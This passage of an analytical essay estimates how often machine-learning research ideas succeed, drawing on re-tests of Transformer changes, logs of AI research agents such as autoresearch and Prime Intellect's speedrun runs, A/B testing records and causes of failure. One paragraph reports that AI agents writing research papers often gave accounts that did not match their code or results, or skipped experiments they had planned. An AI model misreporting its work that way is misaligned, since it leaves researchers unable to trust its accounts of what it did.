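| ReLU² | 0.49 | no | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | no | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 0.34 | no | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | 0.23 | no | 1.18 |

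Only Softpick passed the corrected test at the smaller size and then trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, so the success rate on the strictest count is 1 in 19, or 5%. But every candidate that finished training at 3 billion parameters gained at least 0.9 points, more than four times the seed noise at the smaller size. If those gains are real, at least 7 of the 19 changes (37%) improve a 3-billion-parameter model, and the correction at the smaller size rejected mostly good ideas.

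The higher figure may be too high for two reasons. Zhao and colleagues ran the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven candidates look better. They also trained the larger models on the same 23 billion tokens as the smaller ones, which gave them fewer than 8 tokens per parameter instead of 19. Some of the gains may come from faster learning early in training and could shrink in a longer run. Running the baseline with more seeds would settle the first doubt and take fairly little compute.

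Results from the smaller experiment were also a poor guide to which candidate would gain most at the larger size. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU came seventh at 1.2 billion parameters and first at 3 billion, while Softpick fell from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods and one run of each. The top three methods at 3 billion all include QK-Norm, so they count as closer to one success than to three.

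### The survivor that was a different method

Softpick needs a closer look, because a strict success rate of 1 in 19 depends on it alone. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, models tend to put the surplus weight on the first token. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a function that can set weights to exactly zero. For attention scores x₁, x₂ and so on, the weight of token i is

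max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^xⱼ − 1|.

Zhao and colleagues tested something else under the same name. For n tokens, their weight is

max(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n, 0).

For four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The published Softpick gives 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the re-tested function gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. The re-tested function drops the second token because its softmax weight of 0.24 is just below the average of 0.25.

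The inventors, Zuhri and colleagues, had already tested their version at two model sizes. At 340 million parameters it was about equal to softmax, but at 1.8 billion it did worse on every benchmark they ran. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. Zhao and colleagues say the original work went up to only 340 million parameters, so they seem to have missed this result.

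The inventors mainly wanted to remove the extreme internal values that make a model hard to compress into low-precision numbers, rather than to improve accuracy. Their method removed those values at both sizes.

None of the 19 methods, as published, therefore passed both the corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters and the stability check at 3 billion. The function that Zhao and colleagues built passed both, and a count of useful ideas should include it, but it isn't a published claim that survived a re-test. Besides the simplified HyperConnections, they tested other methods in forms that differed from the published ones. Selective Attention normally builds up its record of which tokens to ignore from layer to layer, but they computed it separately within each layer because of how their code was organized.

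### Similar losses, very different scores

Narang and colleagues compared pre-trained models mainly by loss, and Zhao and colleagues mainly by task accuracy. The choice can change how bad a failed method looks. SSMax, which multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, had a final loss of 2.563, only 3% above the baseline's 2.489. AttnRes, which replaces the usual connection from one layer to the next with a learned mixture of all earlier layers, had a far worse loss of 2.817. Yet the two models had almost the same accuracy, 42.1% and 42.2%, about six points below the baseline.

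SSMax and Sigmoid Attention both had a higher loss than the baseline. Someone who looked only at loss would have found both mildly disappointing and would not have mistaken either for a success. The mismatch therefore gives no direct reason to think that the earlier study's loss-based rates are too high.

Loss was also a poor guide to the improvements. QK-Norm lowered it by 0.012 and Softpick by 0.008, both less than the 0.015 difference between two copies of the unmodified baseline that Zhao and colleagues trained on different brands of chip. The average accuracy of those two copies differed by only 0.01 points.

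Their figures for the Sigmoid Attention failure are inconsistent. They report that LAMBADA accuracy fell from 42% to nearly zero because the model could no longer concentrate on one earlier word, and that each of the other eleven tasks lost 3 to 8 points. Those losses would lower the twelve-task average by at most 11 points, but the reported drop is 16, so either the average or the breakdown must contain an error. The failure itself is not in doubt, because the average also fell by 18 points at the larger model size.

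### How much the shared recipe decides

Neither re-test sampled its methods at random. Zhao and colleagues chose theirs to cover the same broad categories as the 2021 study, and required public code or a sufficiently detailed description, plus at least one published evaluation at half a billion parameters or more. They say their conclusion applies only to this set. A different selection could change the rate substantially. For example, excluding the four changes to the connections between layers, none of which helped, raises the share of apparent improvements from 32% to 40%.

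They also tuned no method individually. Every model used the same learning rate and schedule, which people had developed for models like the baseline. This could hurt a good idea. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's contribution by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so the layers have almost no effect when training begins. Its inventors tuned the training settings and the starting value together. Under the shared recipe it lost 0.9 points, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the layers' contributions may have grown too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens. They didn't try other starting values to test this.

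Both groups defend using the same recipe for every method. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful improvement should not depend much on hyperparameters, and that if poor settings were the main problem, at least a few more methods should have worked by luck. Zhao and colleagues say that tuning each method separately would again make it hard to tell a better method from better tuning.

Their argument makes sense for a team that wants to add a change to a working recipe and doesn't have the compute to search for new settings. It is less relevant to whether an idea would work if well implemented, because a method that needs a different learning rate may work very well once it has one. Giving every method the same tuning budget would remove most of the unfairness, but ten runs per method would take ten times as much compute, which is presumably why neither group did it.

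### Re-tests in other fields

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested finished models whose makers had reported better mathematical reasoning. Because they did not have to retrain the models, a poor result could not be due to a faulty reimplementation of the training method. They ran every model on the same six benchmarks with the same hardware and software, chose good answer-generation settings for each, and repeated the small tests ten times.

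Repeating the runs mattered because some of these benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has 30 questions from a mathematics competition, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The study's main starting model, R1-Distill, a small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A researcher who ran it only once could easily see a five-point difference that was due to chance.

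Ten of the models were made by further reinforcement learning on R1-Distill, nine at 1.5 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement in only one, DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. In the re-test, its three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, no real improvement on the base model's 28.7%.

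The rate of 1 in 10 is stricter than it needs to be. Two of the ten models were meant to give shorter answers, not better ones, and the three Open-RS models are versions of one project, which leaves six projects that aimed at accuracy. One of these, FastCuRL, averaged 52.9% over the six benchmarks, almost the same as DeepScaleR's 53.0% and well above the starting model's 48.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not count FastCuRL as a robust success because its gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems. Judging by the six-benchmark average instead would give two successes in six.

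Other training methods did much better in the same study. Seven models came from reinforcement learning on base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and all seven improved on their starting points. The developer of those base models had also released versions tuned to follow instructions, which were a stronger baseline. Only one of the seven, Open Reasoner Zero, clearly beat its tuned counterpart, scoring higher on five of the six benchmarks.

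Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did best. All six models trained this way improved substantially on an instruction-tuned baseline, though they had the advantage of learning from solutions written by larger models. Across the three groups, 14 of the 23 models beat their starting points. The discouraging result the study is known for applies only to one way of training one kind of model.

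An older example comes from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cites a re-test of 12 neural recommendation methods from prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, in which simple baselines beat 11. The 12 include only methods that the re-testers could reproduce. In the study that Raff cites, better-tuned older methods came out ahead at a similar rate, in 6 of 7 cases, though the two counts may include some of the same papers.

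| Re-test | What the researchers compared | What counts as survival here | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | Changes to a Transformer | Lower final loss | 15 of 51 | 29% |
| Narang and colleagues | The same | Loss lower by more than 0.014 at no extra size or computation | 6 of 51 | 12% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Changes to a Transformer | Accuracy more than two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 of 19 | 32% |
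| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Passing the correction for 19 tests | 2 of 19 | 11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Passing the correction and training at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill | Robust gain in mathematics | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on base models | Gain over the base model | 7 of 7 | 100% |
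| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Gain over the instruction-tuned model | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Re-test cited in *A Code-Level Audit of X* | Neural recommendation methods | Not beaten by simple baselines | 1 of 12 | 8% |

Averaging the rates in this table would be a mistake because they measure different kinds of success. A recommendation method that loses to a simple baseline may still be better than nothing, while a failed Transformer change adds nothing to a model that already works. Both 100% rates come from training a model further on the skill being tested, which is much more likely to work than redesigning attention. For changes to an architecture that many people have already tried to improve, a reasonable estimate of the success rate is about 1 in 10 by the stricter counts and about 3 in 10 by the looser ones.

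Recent work that doesn't fit into the table also finds simple methods hard to beat. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 prediction tasks from studies that had introduced deep learning methods for scientific problems, all published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*-family journals. They had a language model write several simple baselines for each task. In 12 studies, the median baseline did at least as well as the published deep learning model. That is at least a third of the studies, since 36 tasks can come from at most 36 studies. Because the comparison uses the median, the result doesn't depend on picking the luckiest baseline.

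*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) re-tests a newer family of methods, where a language model writes programs and a search procedure repeatedly selects and revises the best ones. With equal budgets, simple baselines were competitive with elaborate search procedures at finding mathematical bounds, designing scaffolds for AI agents and entering machine learning competitions. The choice of search space and the expert knowledge supplied to the model improved results more than the search procedure did. Such a system can therefore find an excellent program even though its elaborate search procedure may not be the reason.

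### From published methods to untested ideas

Re-test rates cover only published methods, and inventors rarely publish a method they have found to be useless. This selection is visible in research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category so that a program can learn to recognize it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 69 studies that proposed a method of this type, and 68 reported their own method as the best overall. The exception was the only study that had registered its plan in advance. A method that ranks first in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it.

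Weak baselines help explain how so many new methods can beat older ones. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares the results papers reported for older methods with the best results on record. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one baseline had scored significantly better in another paper that was already available. Poor tuning may be the cause. Not every weak baseline changes which method wins, but when one does, a re-test with a properly tuned baseline will remove the gain.

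A raw idea has not passed even this imperfect filter, so it should be less likely to work than a published method. How much less likely depends on k, the chance that a working idea gets published divided by the chance that a non-working one does. The odds that a raw idea works are the odds for a published method divided by k. Suppose 10% of published methods work, or odds of 1 to 9. If k is 5, the odds for raw ideas are 1 to 45, or about 2%. If k is 2, they are 1 to 18, or about 5%. Nobody has measured k for Transformer changes. The SMOTE record suggests it could be fairly small, because a filter that passes almost any reported win doesn't separate good ideas from bad ones very well.

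The shared recipe biases the result in the opposite direction. If a method that would work with its own settings has only a 60% chance of showing its benefit under someone else's, then a 10% pass rate in the re-test means about 17% of the published methods would work if well implemented (0.10 / 0.60, ignoring false positives). With k at 5, that corresponds to about 4% of raw ideas.

Those inputs are guesses, and other plausible ones give very different answers. If the shared recipe reveals 90% of the working methods and k is 10, the same re-test rate implies that about 1% of raw ideas work. If it reveals only 40% of them and k is 2, the figure is about 14%. More re-tests of published methods would make the 10% more precise but do little to narrow this range, because the missing information is about unpublished ideas.

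## How often ideas work when every attempt is counted

A complete log of attempts includes the failures that nobody would write up, which re-tests of published ideas leave out. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas. Five work, two more appear to work by luck, and the laboratory publishes all seven. A careful re-test would find that five of the seven published ideas, or 71%, work. Divided by all 100 attempts in the laboratory's log, the same five ideas give a success rate of 5%. Both figures are correct, but only the second estimates the chance that a new, untested idea will work.

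Few such logs existed for AI research until recently, because people seldom record a change they tried for an afternoon and then deleted. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs by themselves, have made these records easy to keep. The software around an agent can save the code and score of every attempt.

A complete log still has biases. Good ideas in it may have failed because of bad code, and bad ones may have passed by luck. People are also more likely to post a log of a search that went well, so searches that found nothing may go unpublished.

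### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program named autoresearch. It consists mainly of about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an AI agent then repeats a cycle that VentureBeat described:

1. The agent reads the training code and picks a change, such as a different learning rate or number of layers.
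2. It edits the code and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes.
3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte of text, a unit that allows fair comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change, and the next attempt has to beat the improved version. If not, it restores the old code.

One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model over two days, and about 20 of them (2.9%) helped. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster.

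That 2.9% is close to Shazeer's 2%, but probably by coincidence, because the agent was making small edits to a short program rather than looking for breakthroughs.

The larger test was more demanding than the five-minute ones. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project from which autoresearch took its training code, has a leaderboard for the training time a model needs to beat GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a set of downstream tasks. Together, the 20 changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, so they passed a downstream evaluation and a modest scale-up as a package. VentureBeat reported that the changes all carried over to larger models, but the published saving is for the whole set. If all 20 contributed equally, each would have saved about 0.6%, which is hard to confirm separately.

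A count of successes is a poor measure of their size. For the previous entry on the same leaderboard, Karpathy and another contributor had switched to a different collection of training text, which cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. That change saved more than twice as much, in percentage terms, as the agent's 20 changes combined. If "working" meant halving the training time, none of the agent's 700 attempts would count.

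### Most of the changes were settings

*Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Tan) reproduces part of a chart from another autoresearch run, in which 15 of 83 experiments (18%) were kept as improvements. The list of kept improvements begins with the unmodified baseline, so the true count may be 14 out of 82. The identifiable changes all adjust something that was already in the code. They include a smaller batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update), a higher learning rate for one part of the model, and a shorter stretch of text for some attention layers.

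Karpathy agreed that this was typical. He wrote on the forum Hacker News that without more specific instructions, the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". One critic replied that older automatic methods would have found most of the same changes faster. Others made a similar point to Kahn's readers, comparing autoresearch to AutoML, a family of programs that have searched for good model designs and settings for years. Karpathy answered that an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments, and that the older architecture searches were far weaker.

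A second round partly supports him. Karpathy told the agent to take inspiration from another public project, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Much of this round was tuning too, but some of the successful changes added new architecture, including an extra connection between layers. Unlike the agent's own guesses, these ideas came from people who had already found them useful.

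Some changes may have succeeded only because of the five-minute limit. The first improvement on Tan's list halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allowed more updates in the same time. Yet one of Karpathy's own improvements on the leaderboard for the full-sized model had been to raise the batch to a million tokens. Both can be right at their own scale. A Hacker News commenter worried that a change which speeds up learning in the first five minutes could leave the model worse at the end of a long run. Karpathy's requirement that changes to *nanochat* work at every model depth is a safeguard against this.

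The rule for keeping changes is also weak, because one lower score is enough. In one published run, the last change the agent kept was a different random seed, which can't be a useful improvement. The agent also reuses one validation set, so some changes will lower the score only because they happen to suit that text.

Tan also reports that the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments (10.5%) in a run on the larger *nanochat* code. This secondhand figure may describe an early stage of the 700-experiment search, since Karpathy said he would leave the program running and announced the longer result soon afterwards. If so, at least nine of those 29 changes were missing from the final 20. In that case, 10.5% is the rate at which changes passed a first test, and 2.9% is closer to the rate at which they also held up when checked again. If the two runs were separate, the difference could come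 from their baselines, because a well-tuned program leaves fewer easy improvements to find.

Other people's runs had still higher success rates. VentureBeat described one user's night of 35 experiments on a small desktop computer, in which 26 failed or crashed and seven succeeded (20%). The software developer Simon Willison described how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's software for filling in web templates. About 120 experiments led to 93 commits (saved changes to the code). The success rate may be lower than 93 out of 120 (78%), because one experiment can produce several commits, and a commit may only tidy up an earlier one. Speeding up ordinary software is also a different problem from improving a model, since a programmer can often see the wasted work in the code.

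### What counts as one idea

Someone who tries five learning rates has made five attempts, but most people would say she had one idea. Counting attempts instead of ideas can change the success rate as much as changing the standard for success.

In an invented example, a team logs 1,000 experiments that test 200 ideas, each with five different settings. Sixty of the ideas beat the baseline at least once, 20 still beat it when the team repeats the best version with new seeds, and ten go on to improve a large model. From the same log, the team could report that 30% of its ideas worked, counting any win, or that 1% of its experiments led to a better large model.

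The successes need grouping too. Three of the kept changes on Tan's list deal with how much earlier text some attention layers can use. The labels suggest that the agent first gave more layers a short attention window, then cut that window from half of the text to a quarter, and finally to an eighth. A researcher might call this one idea with three rounds of tuning. The 11 changes that can be identified fall into about seven such groups. The failed experiments would also collapse into fewer ideas, so this grouping doesn't show that the agent's success rate was about a third lower.

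For estimating the fraction of ideas that would work if well implemented, counting ideas makes more sense than counting runs. The definition of a fair attempt allows for tuning, so trying five learning rates is one test of one idea. But counting an idea as a success whenever any of its versions wins would be misleading, because an idea with 50 versions has 50 chances to get lucky. The success rate per experiment is still useful for predicting how much computation the next improvement will take.

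### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Later logs, from 2026, come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target validation loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions from AI agents as of April. We can't calculate a success rate from the leaderboard because it lists only the entries that worked. But it does show that small experiments can find improvements that also work in large models, since Muon, an optimizer from the contest, was later used to train models as big as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

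The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a track of the contest where the model, with 124 million parameters, and its training data stay fixed. Contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps by changing only the optimizer, the initial parameters and related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents completed about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, while the human record it was compared with took 2,990.

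Dividing the number of items in the winning recipe by the number of runs gives a poor estimate of how often ideas work. The recipe lists nine components and settings, which would be a success rate of about 0.1% over 10,000 runs. But many runs tried new values for the same setting, and about 5% removed parts of a recipe to see whether it still needed them. One round of removals, with some retuning, improved the record by about 20 steps because some components the agent had added were harmful. A count of successes will therefore be too high if changes are only ever added and never removed.

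The log also contains a likely false negative. In the first round, the agents tried two related optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and soon gave up on them. Prime Intellect doubted that all the ideas abandoned this way should have been. A count of successes after the first round would have listed SOAP as a failure, but by the last round both agents' best recipes used it for part of the network.

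In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so that the agents couldn't simply recombine published methods. None of the ideas beat the baseline. This is the most direct evidence here about untested ideas, but it covers only two agents on one narrow problem, and those agents often abandoned ideas before tuning them properly.

The larger study, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, followed in August. In it, 18 frontier models worked on the same problem in 153 runs, some lasting up to eight days, without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by a human was 2,600.

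Prime Intellect set a much stricter standard than autoresearch did. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with seeds it couldn't change, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. The extra margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. The contest had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass the stricter test.

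Of the 20 combinations of model and agent software that Prime Intellect ranks, 19 set at least one valid record below the starting point. This 95% is a success rate for entire searches, each with many attempts, so it is almost no evidence of how likely a single idea is to work. Prime Intellect also usually launched at least three searches per combination and continued the best one. The rate is high partly because the starting point was easy to beat, since the agents knew that a better method existed.

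The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps and closed 82% of the gap to the human record, while some others closed less than 10%. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after testing them with one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalization step because of its scaling bugs.

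Stronger models reran borderline experiments with three seeds and retested failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. The models had similar ideas but very different values of q, as defined earlier.

Measurement skill also mattered. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the agent discovered that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can detect smaller gains with the same compute, and will find more successes among the same ideas.

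### When the product is a paper

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, asked three AI agents to carry out research projects, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

With no successes in 117 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The standard for success is also very different from a fall in validation loss. Some topics, such as operating system design, have little to do with improving AI, and only about 54 of the papers proposed a method. Most of the others were empirical studies, which can't "work" in the sense used here.

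The failures also reflect the agents' experiments more than their ideas. Zhang and colleagues judged that half the papers had too little evidence, for example because they used one small dataset or a single seed. In about a quarter, the agent had not run the experiments it planned. These papers may contain several good ideas that were never properly tested.

An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave 8 of the 39 papers by one agent, Claude Code, a score of at least 6 out of 10, roughly the level needed for acceptance. Reviewers that could also inspect the code and results gave lower scores. In about 38% of all the papers, the text didn't match the code or the recorded results. A success rate should therefore come from scores that the training software records, not from the agent's account of what happened.

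### Experiments on websites

Technology companies have kept complete records of a different kind of experiment, the A/B test, for much longer. In an A/B test, a company shows one random group of users the existing version of a product and another group a changed version, then compares the groups on a measure such as purchases per user. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and two colleagues wrote in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of well-designed, well-run experiments improved the measure they were meant to improve.

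Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that across Microsoft, about a third of experiments had positive results, a third made no clear difference and a third did harm. At Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10% to 20% had positive results. This rate is plausibly lower because teams had already tested and improved these products heavily, which left less to gain from each new idea, as with a well-tuned training recipe.

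These success rates cover only ideas that someone considered good enough to build and show to customers. Many still failed, which suggests that a professional's confidence in an idea is weak evidence that it will work. Prediction studies test this directly. The gains from the ideas were also very uneven. At Bing, an employee proposed changing how ads displayed their headlines, but managers gave the idea low priority and it went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

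The lesson about well-tuned products probably applies to AI research too, as does the value of recording failures, but the percentages don't. A website test measures a finished change on its intended users, while a test on a small model doesn't establish whether the gain will hold at full scale. Website changes are also often simple to build, so fewer should fail because of bad code. Both differences would make the success rate lower for AI ideas, if success means improving a full-sized system.

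One scientist audited 185 of his own ideas and found that 25% had led to a publication. His count starts at a much earlier stage than an A/B test, but publication is a rough measure of whether an idea works. He may have abandoned some good ideas for lack of time, and a paper can report an idea that didn't help. One person's record also can't show how much the rate varies between researchers.

### Rates that differ without conflicting

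| Record | Count | Rate | Kind of idea | Standard | Filter already passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two days (VentureBeat) | about 20 of 700 | 2.9% | Edits to training code | Lower loss, and a joint gain on a larger model | Agent chose to try it |
| Autoresearch, larger code (Tan) | 29 of 276 | 10.5% | Edits to training code | One lower loss | Agent chose to try it |
| Autoresearch, small code (Tan) | 15 of 83 | 18% | Mostly settings | One lower loss | Agent chose to try it |
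| One user's night (VentureBeat) | 7 of 35 | 20% | Edits to training code | Success in a short run | Agent chose to try it |
| Novelty round (Prime Intellect) | none | 0% | New optimizer ideas | Beat the baseline | Novelty check |
| August searches (Prime Intellect) | 19 of 20 | 95% | Entire searches | Record over eight seeds | Usually the best of several searches |
| Research papers (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 of 117 | 0% | Computer science projects | Leading conference | Agent chose and developed it |
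| Microsoft experiments | about a third | 33% | Product changes | Improved the intended measure | Team chose to build it |
| Google and Bing experiments | not given | 10–20% | Product changes | Positive result | Team chose to build it |
| One scientist's audit | about 46 of 185 | 25% | Research ideas | Publication | Worth recording |

Much of the gap between autoresearch's 2.9% and Microsoft's 33% could come from counting different things. If the agent ran an average of five experiments per idea, its 700 experiments tested 140 ideas, and 20 successes would make the rate 14%. If several of those 20 were versions of one idea, the rate would be lower than that. Microsoft's teams had also discarded many ideas before building anything. If they had built three times as many and none of the additional ones had worked, their rate would have been 11%.

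Differences in the other direction come from how strict the standard is. In autoresearch, a small change to a setting counts as a success if it lowers the loss even slightly, so a rate of 10% or 20% is unsurprising when the code has not been tuned much. The same agent could easily have a success rate of 1% or less with new methods that have to beat a strong recipe, hold up over several seeds and improve a large model. None of these logs measures that rate well, because their successes are mostly adjustments and known methods, and the one round that required new ideas produced no successes.

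## Why sound ideas fail in competent hands

Most ideas fail even when the code is correct. In the 2021 re-test of 51 Transformer variants, the inventors of six techniques reviewed and approved the code, yet most of the variants still didn't help. A plausible idea can fail because it fixes something that wasn't limiting the model, because the baseline already has the same gain, or because it disrupts settings that people tuned together. It can also reduce arithmetic without reducing running time, or help a small model but not a large one. Failure at scale is the most expensive kind, because a team may discover it only after paying for a large training run.

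### Fixing something that was not the bottleneck

The benefit of changing one part of a system is limited by how much that part was holding the system back. If a part takes a share s of the running time, removing it speeds the system up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and no replacement can do better.

Many ideas for improving attention run into this limit. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length, and researchers have proposed dozens of substitutes that need less. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, told Patel that this line of research frustrated him. In typical models, the feed-forward layers use more computation than the comparisons do, unless the text is very long.

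An idea that reduces the work of comparing tokens in a Transformer could be nearly worthless for short messages and valuable for whole books. In a standard Transformer that represents each token with d numbers, comparing the tokens of an n-token text and combining the results takes about 4nd operations per token in each layer. Everything else in the layer takes about 24d². The comparisons therefore account for about n/(n + 6d) of the arithmetic, which is the most that such an idea could save. With d at 4,096, that is 7.7% for a text of 2,048 tokens and 80% for one of 100,000.

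*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) included one of these substitutes, the Performer, in a large comparison. The computation needed for its attention grows only in proportion to the text's length, but at the lengths used in the study, the Performer needed just 4% to 6% fewer operations than an ordinary Transformer with about the same number of parameters.

Finding out what limits how well a model learns is much harder than measuring where a program spends its time, and researchers often rely on explanations that nobody has tested. Batch normalization is a well-known example. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to rescale the signals inside a network, using the average and spread of each batch of examples. They argued that it helped by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as the earlier layers learned. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar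 and colleagues deliberately brought the shifting back by adding changing random noise after normalization, and the networks still trained about as well as with ordinary batch normalization. They proposed instead that batch normalization helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change.

Batch normalization worked whether or not the 2015 explanation for it was right. But someone who accepted that explanation and built a better way to stop layer inputs from shifting during training might have solved a problem that wasn't limiting performance. A method's success is therefore weak evidence for its inventor's explanation of why it works, and even weaker evidence for new ideas derived from that explanation.

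### Gains the baseline already has

Two good ideas may remove the same waste. Suppose that 20% of a training run's computation goes on recovering from unstable steps. A change that prevents four fifths of this waste saves 16% of the computation. A second change that is equally effective on its own would then save only 3.2%, four fifths of the remaining 4%. Its inventor could still have correctly measured a 16% saving on a baseline without the first change. Similarly, in the re-tests, GeGLU clearly beat ReLU but added nothing to a model that already had SwiGLU.

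AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts each parameter separately using its recent gradients, which indicate how it should change. Muon and SOAP treat each layer's parameters as a matrix and take account of how they vary together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared these and other optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP still beat AdamW, but they no longer clearly beat NAdamW, which is AdamW with a small change to how it uses past gradients. A team that had already made that change would have gained little from the more elaborate methods.

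Sometimes a better setting for the existing method gives the same gain as the new idea. Several optimizer papers took their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for many of the new optimizers.

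*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) reports a similar result for a refinement of Muon that changes the schedule of weight decay, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero at each step. About 90% of the refinement's advantage on small models disappeared once ordinary Muon's learning rate and weight decay were tuned as carefully. The remaining 10% looked real and changed with scale in an unusual way, described below.

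### A recipe tuned as a whole

Researchers have spent years adjusting the parts of modern training recipes to work together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by restoring older parts, one at a time, to a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recording how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. For example, restoring an older placement of the normalization step required 87% more computation, and restoring an older way of encoding word positions required 44% more.

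If the separate penalties for four such parts multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four old parts. Gundlach and colleagues found it was only 1.33 times as efficient when they compared curves fitted to many runs, and 2.7 times when they compared individual training runs. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, but by both methods the old parts together did less harm than their separate penalties predicted.

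The separate penalties multiplied to too large a total, which suggests that the modern parts depend on one another. If two parts had instead done the same job, removing either would have had little effect, because the other would still have been there, and the total would have been too small. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the dependence between parts with the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T, which might run far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T.

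A new idea is added to a training recipe tuned for something else, and the mismatch can hide its benefit. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, but about 0.6 for Lion and 0.5 for Kron, two other optimizers. Someone who replaced AdamW with Kron and kept the weight decay at 0.1 would have concluded that Kron was no better.

Giving a new method a fair tuning budget helps, but there are too many combinations of settings to test them all. Wen and colleagues tuned eight settings for AdamW, and testing just three values of each in every combination would take 3⁸ = 6,561 runs. Instead, they changed one setting at a time and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. This is thorough by the field's standards, but it can miss an improvement that requires changing two settings together.

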